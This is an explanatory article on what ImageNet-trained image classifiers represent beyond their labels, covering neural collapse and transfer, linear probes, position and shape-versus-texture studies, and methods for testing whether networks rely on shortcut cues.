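$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between representations of images in the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between images in general. Complete collapse would give a value of 1. A 50-layer ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored 0.349, so two images of the same class were still about 65% as far apart as two images in general.

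They compared cross-entropy with eight other losses, training eight networks with each of the nine. To test whether the features were useful for other tasks, they froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the penultimate layer for eight other collections of photographs. The table shows results for five of the losses on two of these collections, Cars, which is labeled by car model, and Pets, which is labeled by cat and dog breed.

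| Loss | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on Cars | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Cosine softmax, which compares only the angles between $h$ and the class weights, raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but lowered accuracy on Cars by more than 23. Anyone who chose between these networks by ImageNet score would have picked the one that had lost more of the information that distinguishes cars. Accuracy on Pets fell much less, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. A representation that clusters tightly by ImageNet class still separates those classes well.

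The losses differ in several ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that clustering caused the decline. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only the temperature of cosine softmax. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to about 77.5% and then levelled off, after which tighter clustering kept reducing accuracy on Cars without improving it on ImageNet.

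Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference to the representations in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so the damage was mostly confined to the end of the network. When they retrained whole networks on Cars instead of freezing them, the network first trained with squared error reached 91.4% accuracy, and the one first trained with cross-entropy reached 91.3%. Retraining can create new features, so these scores don't prove that the details of cars were still there. But together with the similarity of the earlier layers, they suggest that a property missing from the penultimate layer may be present in an earlier one.

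Later work supports the link between clustering and poor transfer, with some exceptions. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be worse at classifying new categories (correlation $-0.60$) and better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation $0.77$). To address this, they added a loss term that keeps representations apart in the main part of the network, and encouraged collapse only near the output.

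Tight clusters don't always make features less useful. *Orthogonal Projection Loss* (Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a loss that pulls images of the same class together and sets different classes at right angles. The paper reported better results on new categories with only a few examples each, and on familiar categories in a new visual style. Clustering hurts when it removes differences that the new task needs, and an average score over new categories cannot show whether it removed the ones needed to tell the colour of a lead.

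### Mirrored dogs and shifted colours

A property is irrelevant to the loss only if it doesn't help to predict the label, and *augmentation*, which alters training images at random, can deliberately make a property irrelevant. Suppose 70% of the beagles in a training set face left, but only 50% of the basset hounds do. With equal numbers of both breeds, a left-facing dog has a 58% chance of being a beagle, so the direction it faces is a weak but useful clue. If training mirrors every image with a probability of one half, half the dogs of each breed face left on average. Direction then no longer helps to predict the breed, and any effect it has on the class scores only interferes with the prediction.

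Colour jitter has a similar effect on hue, because it shifts the colours of each image at random. A strawberry may be red on one pass and purplish on the next, with the same label both times. This should weaken a reliance on red like the one GoogLeNet has for recognising strawberries. The effect depends on how large the shifts are, since a small change of hue leaves a ripe strawberry redder than a lime. However, colour is often a legitimate clue, and strong jitter stops the network from using it.

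Both methods teach *invariance*, which means that the output stays the same when the property changes. But they require it only of the class probabilities, so a network can fit the labels equally well by moving information about which way the dog faces into the invisible directions or by merging the two versions in an early layer, which permanently loses the difference.

Experiments on augmentation have so far measured clustering more than particular properties. Kornblith et al. found that adding augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much, but Harun et al. cite their own earlier work, in which augmentation strongly influenced how far the intermediate layers collapsed. These results may be compatible, since they concern different layers and measures. Neither shows what happened to facing or hue, because class separation combines every kind of difference between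 two images.

If an engineer later adds an output for which way the dog faces, the augmentation procedure must swap the labels "left" and "right" whenever it mirrors an image. If it mirrors half the images without swapping their labels, half of all the labels will be wrong, and the new output will learn nothing about the dog's direction.

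## Can an unlabelled property still be read from the network?

Researchers usually test whether a property can be read from a network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's frozen representation. Kornblith and colleagues used linear probes to read car models from ImageNet networks, but a car model is still a category. Other researchers have often found position, size, pose and number in networks trained only on category names. However, a high probe score can have less interesting explanations, and even a valid score doesn't show that the network uses the property to classify images.

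### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the penultimate layer of the 50-layer ResNet records the colour of a piece of fruit. We collect 500 photographs of bananas and 500 of cucumbers, both of which are ImageNet classes, and note whether each fruit is yellow or green. (Unripe bananas are green, and overripe cucumbers turn yellow.) Then we run the photographs through the network without changing its weights, and save the layer's 2,048 outputs $h$ for each one.

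The probe has 2,048 weights of its own, $a$, and a constant $c$. It computes

$$s = a \cdot h + c$$

and answers "yellow" if $s$ is positive and "green" otherwise. We adjust $a$ and $c$ until the probe gets the colours right on 800 of the photographs, then test it on the other 200. For a property that varies continuously, such as position, $s$ itself is the estimate, and the score measures how closely the estimates follow the true values.

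We need the separate test photographs because the probe has 2,049 adjustable constants and only 800 training examples. With that many constants, it can usually reproduce every training label, even if we assign the labels by tossing a coin.

Say the probe gets 184 of the 200 test photographs right, or 92%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Half the fruit is yellow, so guessing would give 50%. If we shuffle the colour labels among the photographs and retrain the probe, it should score about 50% on the test photographs. A much higher score would suggest a mistake in the procedure, such as using some photographs for both training and testing.

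Next, we train the probe on a ResNet with random weights, and it scores 70%. Training on class names therefore accounts for at most 22 percentage points of the trained network's 92%. Untrained networks can do surprisingly well on such tests. Using the images of large letters made of small ones, Hermann and Lampinen could read both letters from an untrained AlexNet with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

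### Bananas are usually yellow

The most serious rival explanation is that the probe detects the class and predicts the colour from that. If 90% of the bananas are yellow and 90% of the cucumbers are green, someone told only the name of the fruit could answer "yellow" for bananas and "green" for cucumbers and be right on 180 of the 200 test photographs. The probe's 184 is hardly better, since either score could easily vary by four photographs through chance. The class is also easy for the probe to detect, because the network separates its classes most clearly in the penultimate layer.

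We split the test photographs by whether the fruit has its usual colour. The probe is right on 176 of the 180 photographs where it does, but on only 8 of the 20 where it doesn't, so it calls most green bananas yellow. The network may still contain the colour information, because class predicted colour so well in the training photographs that the probe could gain little accuracy by using anything else.

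The fair test is to train and test a new probe only on bananas, half yellow and half green, so that the name of the fruit gives no clue to the colour.

| Method | Bananas and cucumbers | Bananas only, half of them green |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |
| Rule that uses only the class | 90% | 50% |
| Probe on the untrained network | 70% | 66% |
| Probe on the trained network | 92% | 85% |

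The 85% is lower than the 92% but more informative about colour. It shows that the representation distinguishes yellow bananas from green ones, and the comparison with 66% suggests that training made the difference easier to read. If the new probe had scored 52%, we could have learned almost nothing about colour from the same 92% in the other column.

A property can also correlate with something other than the class. Distant objects look smaller, for example, so a probe for distance might be measuring size. *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, a conference abstract, addresses this problem using VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. Predictions from the network's activations had a correlation of 0.77 with the true depths of objects in 465 photographs, and the activations still carried information about depth after size was controlled for.

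### Position, size and pose

In 2016, Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins and colleagues tested many such properties at once. *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (Yamins, 2017) describes their 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. They varied each object's position, size and pose, and placed it on an unrelated photograph. A probe therefore couldn't predict a boat's position from its category or from the background.

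Hong and colleagues trained a convolutional network to name categories in ImageNet photographs, leaving out the eight categories that appeared in their test images. At several points during training, they measured how well linear readouts could recover other properties from the network. Estimates of an object's horizontal position improved as the network got better at naming categories, and also from each of the six layers to the next. They found the same for the object's size, its rotation and every other property they measured. Yamins calls the result unexpected, because the training was meant to make the network's category answer independent of position.

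Yamins points out in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* that each stage of processing can only lose information or pass it on, so later layers can't contain more information about the object's position than the image does. But an early stage may hold a property in a form so "tangled" with everything else that a simple readout can't recover it, and later stages can untangle it. To locate a chair in a cluttered photograph, for example, a readout must separate the chair from the background, which no weighted sum of pixels can do in general. A network that has learned to recognise objects has already done much of this separation.

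How well a property can be read therefore depends on the difficulty of the images. Hong and colleagues also recorded from visual areas of monkeys' brains. For their complex images, every property could be read best from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, but for simple striped patches, position and orientation were easier to read from a model of the first visual area. Image difficulty probably also explains why Hong and colleagues found that training improved the readout, while Hermann and Lampinen found that it suppressed irrelevant features. Hermann and Lampinen's images each contained a single artificial shape, so even random filters preserved much of what a probe needed, and training had less to add.

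Two other studies of brains and networks found similar signs of unlabelled properties. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports that information about object location emerged in networks trained to categorise objects, not locate them. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in the top layers of such networks that respond to orientation without being selective for complex objects.

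### How a network can tell left from right

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, studied position in a different sense. They tested whether a network's activations at one point of its grid reveal where in the image that point lies, regardless of what the image shows. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, one might expect a patch of grass to produce the same activations on the left of the image as on the right.

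Researchers froze VGG16 and a 152-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, and removed the output layer and the final averaging. They then trained a small readout, a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, to produce a map whose values rise steadily from the left edge of the image to the right. They scored the map by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted values are in exactly the right order and about 0 when there is no relation. On natural photographs, the score was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for the ResNet, but only 0.012 when they trained the same readout directly on the pixels. The ResNet's score was 0.987 on a completely black image, so the information about position must have come from the network, not the picture.

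Islam and colleagues traced the position information largely to *zero-padding*. When a filter reaches the edge of an image, part of it extends past the image, and the network fills the missing area with zeros. This changes the activations near the edge. Each later layer carries the effect further inward, which fits the rise in score from 0.101 in VGG16's first block of layers to 0.657 in its last. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the score for all blocks combined from 0.742 to 0.381. Some of that drop may have come from disturbing a network that had learned its weights with padding. But adding a border of zeros two pixels wide also raised the score of a readout applied directly to image pixels from 0.012 to 0.397.

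It is less clear how much of this information comes from training on class names. Islam and colleagues don't report results for an untrained VGG16 or ResNet, and padding would mark the edges in an untrained network too. They did compare VGG16 networks trained on different tasks. The score was 0.742 after training on class names, 0.969 after training to mark the most eye-catching region of an image, and 0.982 after training to label the category of every pixel. Training on labels that depend on location evidently makes position easier to read from the network.

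These readouts also took the whole grid of activations as input. The ResNet's penultimate layer averages each filter's activations over the grid, so it may retain much less of this information.

### Fine differences under coarse labels

Breed is an unlabelled property if the only label is "dog". In 2016, Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros tested whether a network learns such properties. They merged the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 broader ones by moving up the WordNet hierarchy, and trained AlexNet on the broader classes. They then classified each photograph by the original class of its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, which required no new weights. The network could still tell many of the original classes apart, though less accurately than one trained on all 1,000.

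An unlabelled property can sometimes be read from a network even after apparent neural collapse, in which long training brings all the images in a class towards the same representation. In 2023, Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs. They trained a network on the five labels until the representations within each pair seemed to have collapsed, then used a clustering procedure to sort the representations into groups without any labels. The groups matched the original ten classes so well that the recovered labels were 93% accurate on the test images, nearly as good as ordinary training on all ten.

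A probe or clustering procedure can succeed here because it responds to the size of a difference relative to the variation around it, not its absolute size. Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers averages 0.501 for left-facing beagles and 0.499 for right-facing ones, a difference so small that a plot of all the classes would show the beagles as a single point. If the number's standard deviation within each group is only 0.0005, the averages are four standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would classify about 98% of the beagles correctly if the variation follows a bell curve.

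Such tiny differences may be as fragile as the trace of a feature left in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder. CIFAR-10's classes are also whole kinds of object, such as ships and frogs, which look much less alike than a beagle and its mirror image. The experiment shows that usable information can remain despite apparent collapse, but we can't assume that this holds for every unlabelled property.

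### Counting and comparing

The results for number are more modest. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder showed pictures of dots to a network trained only to name objects in ImageNet photographs. Without further training, just under a tenth of the units in its last convolutional layer responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. Their responses became less precise as the number grew, so the network distinguished 2 dots from 3 more clearly than 20 from 21. Two years later, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found similar units in networks with random weights, so a rough sensitivity to number doesn't depend on learning to name objects. This sensitivity is much less precise than accurate counting, which Huang and Chang's vision transformer could do only after further training on that task.

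Judging whether two objects are the same has proved harder. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained convolutional networks on abstract visual puzzles, and the networks had much more trouble with same-different puzzles than with puzzles about spatial arrangement. In 2022, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that ResNets could learn to judge sameness when the test images closely resembled the training images. Accuracy dropped substantially when the shapes were drawn in a different style, even though the relation between them hadn't changed. Both teams trained the network itself and not just a new output layer, so their results concern what these networks can learn and are only indirect evidence about what an ImageNet network already represents.

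There is a simple reason why a linear probe may fail at this task. Suppose an image contains two objects, each either round (1) or square (0), and the representation consists of just those two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The probe computes $s(x,y) = a_1 x + a_2 y + c$ and should give a positive value for two objects of the same shape and a negative one otherwise. But for any choice of constants,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0) = a_1 + a_2 + 2c$$

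The left-hand sum would have to be positive and the middle one negative, which is impossible. The probe fails even though the representation contains both shapes exactly. If an earlier layer had computed whether $x$ and $y$ differ and passed on the answer as a third number, the probe would need only that number.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a more complex probe may still find it. When Islam and colleagues increased their readout from one layer to three, the score for VGG16 rose from 0.742 to 0.830. But a sufficiently complex probe can do visual processing of its own. It might work out a property that no simple output layer could get from the same activations, so its success would be weak evidence that the information was ready for use.

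### From reading a property to testing its use

A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the property. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape, but Hermann and Lampinen cite researchers who probed the convolutional layers of one such network and could read shape more accurately than texture. Ranking the two features by probe accuracy would have wrongly suggested that shape mattered more to the classification.

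In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", to measure how sensitive a class score is to a property. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", we collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept vector $v$. For each zebra photograph, we then calculate how fast the zebra logit would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

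$$S = \frac{\partial z_{\text{zebra}}}{\partial h} \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, because even a meaningless direction can produce a high or low score by chance.

The score counts only the sign of $S$, not its size. It is also of little use at the penultimate layer of a ResNet, where the logit is a weighted sum and $S$ is $w_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v$ for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. And a positive $S$ doesn't guarantee any effect on the answer, because $v$ may be one of the directions that raise every logit equally and so don't change the loss.

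A more direct test is to remove the direction and see what happens to the output. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, we replace $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\, u$$

which leaves no component along $u$. At the penultimate layer, this changes each logit by $-(u \cdot h)(w_k \cdot u)$. Take logits of 5 for beagle, 3 for basset and 1 for bloodhound, and suppose that $u$ is the direction for a red lead and $u \cdot h$ is 2. If $w_k \cdot u$ is 0.5 for beagle, $-0.5$ for basset and 0 for bloodhound, the new logits are 4, 4 and 1. The beagle's probability falls from 0.867 to 0.488, level with the basset. If $w_k \cdot u$ is 0.5 for all three, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities don't change at all. A probe could be equally accurate in both cases.

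Removing a direction can also give misleading results. If most of the dogs on red leads in our pictures are beagles, the direction we find for the lead will partly encode the breed, and removing it will lower the beagle score even if the network doesn't use leads to classify dogs. As with bananas and colour, we can avoid this problem by finding the direction within a single class. Removing a random direction gives a useful comparison. So does replacing the component along $u$ with its average over many images, because the network may never normally produce a value of zero. If the output doesn't change, the network may still be using a second copy of the property in another direction, so we should also train a new probe after the removal.

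### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated features, so switching one off can remove useful features along with the one we want to test. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate these features. It converts the network's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero or nearly so for any one image, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to one recognisable feature.

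*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test and reduce reliance on shortcuts. AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both already trained on ImageNet, were trained further on two tasks. The first was to tell malignant skin tumours from benign ones. Half of the benign training images showed coloured bandages, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did, so a bandage was an easy but medically worthless sign that a tumour was benign. The second task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when 95% of each appeared on the matching background, water or land.

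They trained a sparse autoencoder on the penultimate layer's activations, using a loss that combined reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of the hidden activations. They then used a small set of images labelled for the shortcut to measure how strongly each autoencoder unit correlated with the presence of the bandage or the background. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the activations, and passed these to the network's unchanged output layer.

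The table shows accuracy on the group of images with the worst results, such as malignant tumours with bandages, when Ahsan and colleagues used 25 labelled images from each of four groups.

| Network and task | Before | After muting 1% of units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, skin tumours | 33.5% | 74.9% |
| ResNet, birds | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| AlexNet, skin tumours | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2% | 41.2% |

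The ResNet's average accuracy across groups also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0% on tumours and from 82.7% to 90.8% on birds. The output layer did not change, so the activations must already have contained the information needed to recognise many of the malignant tumours, but the signal from the bandages outweighed it. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses a property than a probe could give.

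The method worked less well on AlexNet. For birds, retraining the output layer on the same 100 labelled images gave 58.4% accuracy on the worst group, against 41.2% for muting. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that muting works most consistently when specific units clearly encode the shortcut, as in the ResNet trained on tumours. Accuracy barely changed as they muted more units, until they had muted over 70%. They interpret this as a stable separation between the shortcut and the useful features, but it also means that the effect can't be traced to a precise set of units. They report no comparison with muting randomly chosen units, which would help to settle this. Because they had trained all the networks further on these tasks, the results don't show how much an ordinary ImageNet network relies on backgrounds.

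### Changing the picture instead

All these interventions can produce activations that no real photograph would. Researchers can avoid this by changing the image and leaving the network alone, as in the test that recolours the beagle's lead. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, state the requirement as an equation. If $I(s_1)$ and $I(s_2)$ are two versions of an image that differ only in a property $s$ that should be irrelevant, a classifier that ignores $s$ satisfies

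$$P(\hat t \mid I(s_1)) = P(\hat t \mid I(s_2))$$

where $\hat t$ is its prediction.

A probe, a concept vector and a recoloured lead all require somebody to think of the property first. Li and Xu's method searches for the property instead. It uses a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, and looks for a direction in which to change those numbers so that the classifier's prediction changes as much as possible. A penalty keeps the direction away from the class itself, since turning a beagle into a basset hound would obviously change the prediction. A person then looks at a series of images generated along that direction and names what is changing, for example a face that grows older while a classifier's prediction of gender shifts. Naming the change depends on the generator changing one thing at a time. If the face also gains glasses as it ages, the person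 can't tell from the images alone which of the two the classifier responded to.

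## Which cues does the network's class decision rest on?

Testing a network on photographs in which two cues point to different classes can also show which cues it uses. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, an ImageNet network much like AlexNet. CaffeNet classified it as a jaguar, although ImageNet has a class for studio couches. Khurshudov then tried several commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, and none recognised the sofa once he had turned the picture on its side.

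Khurshudov suggested that the network relies on coat patterns because it has to tell ImageNet's leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart. A jaguar has large rings with a small spot inside, a leopard has smaller rings, and a cheetah has plain spots. A big cat's outline changes with every pose, but its coat is visible in almost any photograph of it. A network could therefore do well by adding up spots of the right kind from anywhere in the image, and spotted sofas are too rare in training for this to cause many errors. This explanation was a guess based on one sofa, and Khurshudov did not test whether the network was responding to the spots or to something else, such as the colour of the fabric.

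This kind of failure is usually called *shortcut learning*. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as everyday use. Shortcuts differ from rules that only memorise the training images, which already fail on new images from the same source.

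Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so position predicted the label as well as shape did. The network correctly classified new images that followed the same pattern, but when a star appeared in one of the moons' positions, the network classified it as a moon.

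### A bird feeder without a bird

A shortcut can be a feature outside the object. In 2023, Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet classifiers for shortcuts without listing candidates beforehand. For the training images of each class, they took the 2,048 products of activations and weights that make up the logit. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. Each direction makes its own contribution to the logit. People looked at the training images with the largest contribution from a given direction and judged whether these images had the object or something else in common.

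One direction for the class "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders. To confirm this, the researchers collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird". They did the same for many other classes, and the photographs can test any ImageNet classifier, not just the one they had searched.

"Bird feeder" is not an ImageNet class, so no available answer for the feeder photographs was correct. A person choosing from the same list might also say "hummingbird." But the experiment does show that a feeder can produce this answer without a bird in the photograph, so the network might mislabel a sparrow at a feeder as a hummingbird.

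In 2021, Brandon Carter and colleagues at MIT published a procedure for finding how little of an image a network needs to classify it confidently. The procedure repeatedly masks the pixels that matter least to the network's confidence, and stops before the confidence falls below a chosen level. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, could still make confident predictions with 95% of the image masked. That left about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, and people could make out nothing meaningful in them. The 95% figure is for CIFAR-10 only. On ImageNet, the researchers found that pixels near the border could be enough for a confident prediction.

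The remaining pixels are sufficient for the network's answer but may not be necessary, because the network may also use the object when the whole image is available. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the networks ignore the object. The procedure also looks for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence, so they are far from a typical 5% of the image.

The selected pixels still contained real information about the class. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on those pixels alone, and these networks did well on test images reduced in the same way. Some of the information may lie in the pixels' positions, since an existing network's predictions had determined which pixels to keep.

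### Silhouettes and glass animals

The spots on Khurshudov's sofa were part of the object, unlike the feeder, and the sofa's shape was clearly visible. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested whether networks can use an object's shape when its surface is misleading or missing.

The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. People readily named the shapes, but the top answer of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, matched the shape for only 5 of the 40 and the texture for only 4. Most of its answers matched neither. On average, it ranked the correct shape 209th out of 1,000 classes. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top choices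 were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the training photographs could explain this difference. A sofa can have almost any pattern, so its surface is weak evidence of its class, while a leopard's coat varies much less. An animal's outline also changes with its pose. This is close to Khurshudov's explanation, although it makes the leopard-print sofa a little more surprising, since shape should count for sofas.

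In the next experiment, VGG-19 and AlexNet classified photographs of 20 glass figurines, and both networks' top answers were wrong for all of them. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site" and a polar bear "can opener". It included "grand piano" among its five best guesses for a glass piano, but failed on five more glass pianos that Baker and colleagues found. The networks' top answers were also wrong for all 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 listed "envelope" among its five best guesses for 19 of the drawings, perhaps because an envelope is also white with thin black lines.

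These pictures are unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the whole image was unfamiliar. The objects also had little or no background to help identify them. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks did better than chance on photographs with the object removed.

The final experiment is more informative because it separates *global shape*, the arrangement of the whole object, from *local shape*, the form of its smaller parts and stretches of contour. When Baker and colleagues disrupted the global shape but kept local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels they had given the ordinary shapes. When the researchers altered the local contours and kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

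Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks have some access to local shape and none to global shape. The claim about global shape is too strong, because the experiments measured only the networks' answers. They also describe a "latency problem", in which a network could hold information about shape that other cues overshadow, so the networks may have information about global shape that they don't use.

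### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test of shape against texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) They used *style transfer*, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to make fairly natural-looking images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

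Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images. They used 16 everyday categories, including cats, cars and bottles, and grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to match. All four networks had classified the original photographs and textures correctly, so if a network did not follow one of the cues, the reason could not simply be that it had never learned that category. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

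The measure of preference counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. So when ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

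Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Since the same convolutional design can learn to prefer shape, the preference for texture is not built into it.

Local cues are very useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that cannot relate details more than nine pixels apart. It had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the repainted images. A standard ResNet-50 can combine information across the whole image, but training puts little pressure on it to do so when small patches already identify the class, for the same reason that networks favored easy features in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

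### Weakening one cue at a time

After this study, many researchers described ImageNet networks as "texture-biased". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test doesn't support that description.

Their main objection is that the test measures preference instead of reliance. It shows which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes, but in most photographs they indicate the same one. A network might rely on shape to recognise ordinary cats and still follow texture when shown a cat with elephant skin.

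They also see three problems with the test itself. Style transfer copies colours and bits of contour from the texture image along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from every position receives much more evidence for the texture. Finally, the icons that people clicked on showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. The icons alone probably couldn't produce a shape bias of 95.9%, but they could have raised it.

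Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the same 16 categories. For each cue, they measured

$$\text{share of accuracy kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the altered photographs}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, because its 36 pieces were about 37 pixels wide, too small to hold most parts of an object. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to preserve strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

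Twenty people classified the photographs after seeing each one for 0.2 seconds. They clicked on written names instead of icons, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. Burgert and colleagues added up each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in the right category and counted the answer as correct if the total was above 0.5.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
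|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the images' texture was weakened, but only 28% when their local shape was disrupted by shuffling pieces of each image. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

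Newer training, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, raised the ResNet-50's figure for local shape from 28% to 62% without changing its design. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did about as well. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 stayed below 25% despite modern training. CLIP, a network trained on images together with text, came closest to people's results.

The cues a network uses also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and medical images, and smoothing the texture reduced performance much more on satellite images than on everyday photographs. Many land types, such as fields, have a distinctive surface but no characteristic outline. The medical networks depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets.

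### How comparable are the alterations?

Burgert and colleagues selected most of the 800 photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. They added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens, which had too few high-confidence photographs. Photographs classified with high confidence may contain several strong cues, so removing one cue would harm classification less than it would for typical photographs.

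A wider test suggests that the choice of photographs matters for texture. When Burgert and colleagues altered photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Weakening texture therefore removed 38% of accuracy, compared with about 20% in the smaller test. The photographs may not be the only reason for the difference, because choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder than choosing among 16. A beagle with a smoothed coat is still obviously a dog, but it may be hard to distinguish from other breeds.

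Disrupting local shape did more damage than weakening texture in 88% of the classes. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual classes or on photographs the network classified confidently. Zebra, corn and spider's web were among the classes least affected by shuffling, because their patterns are easy to recognise from a small piece.

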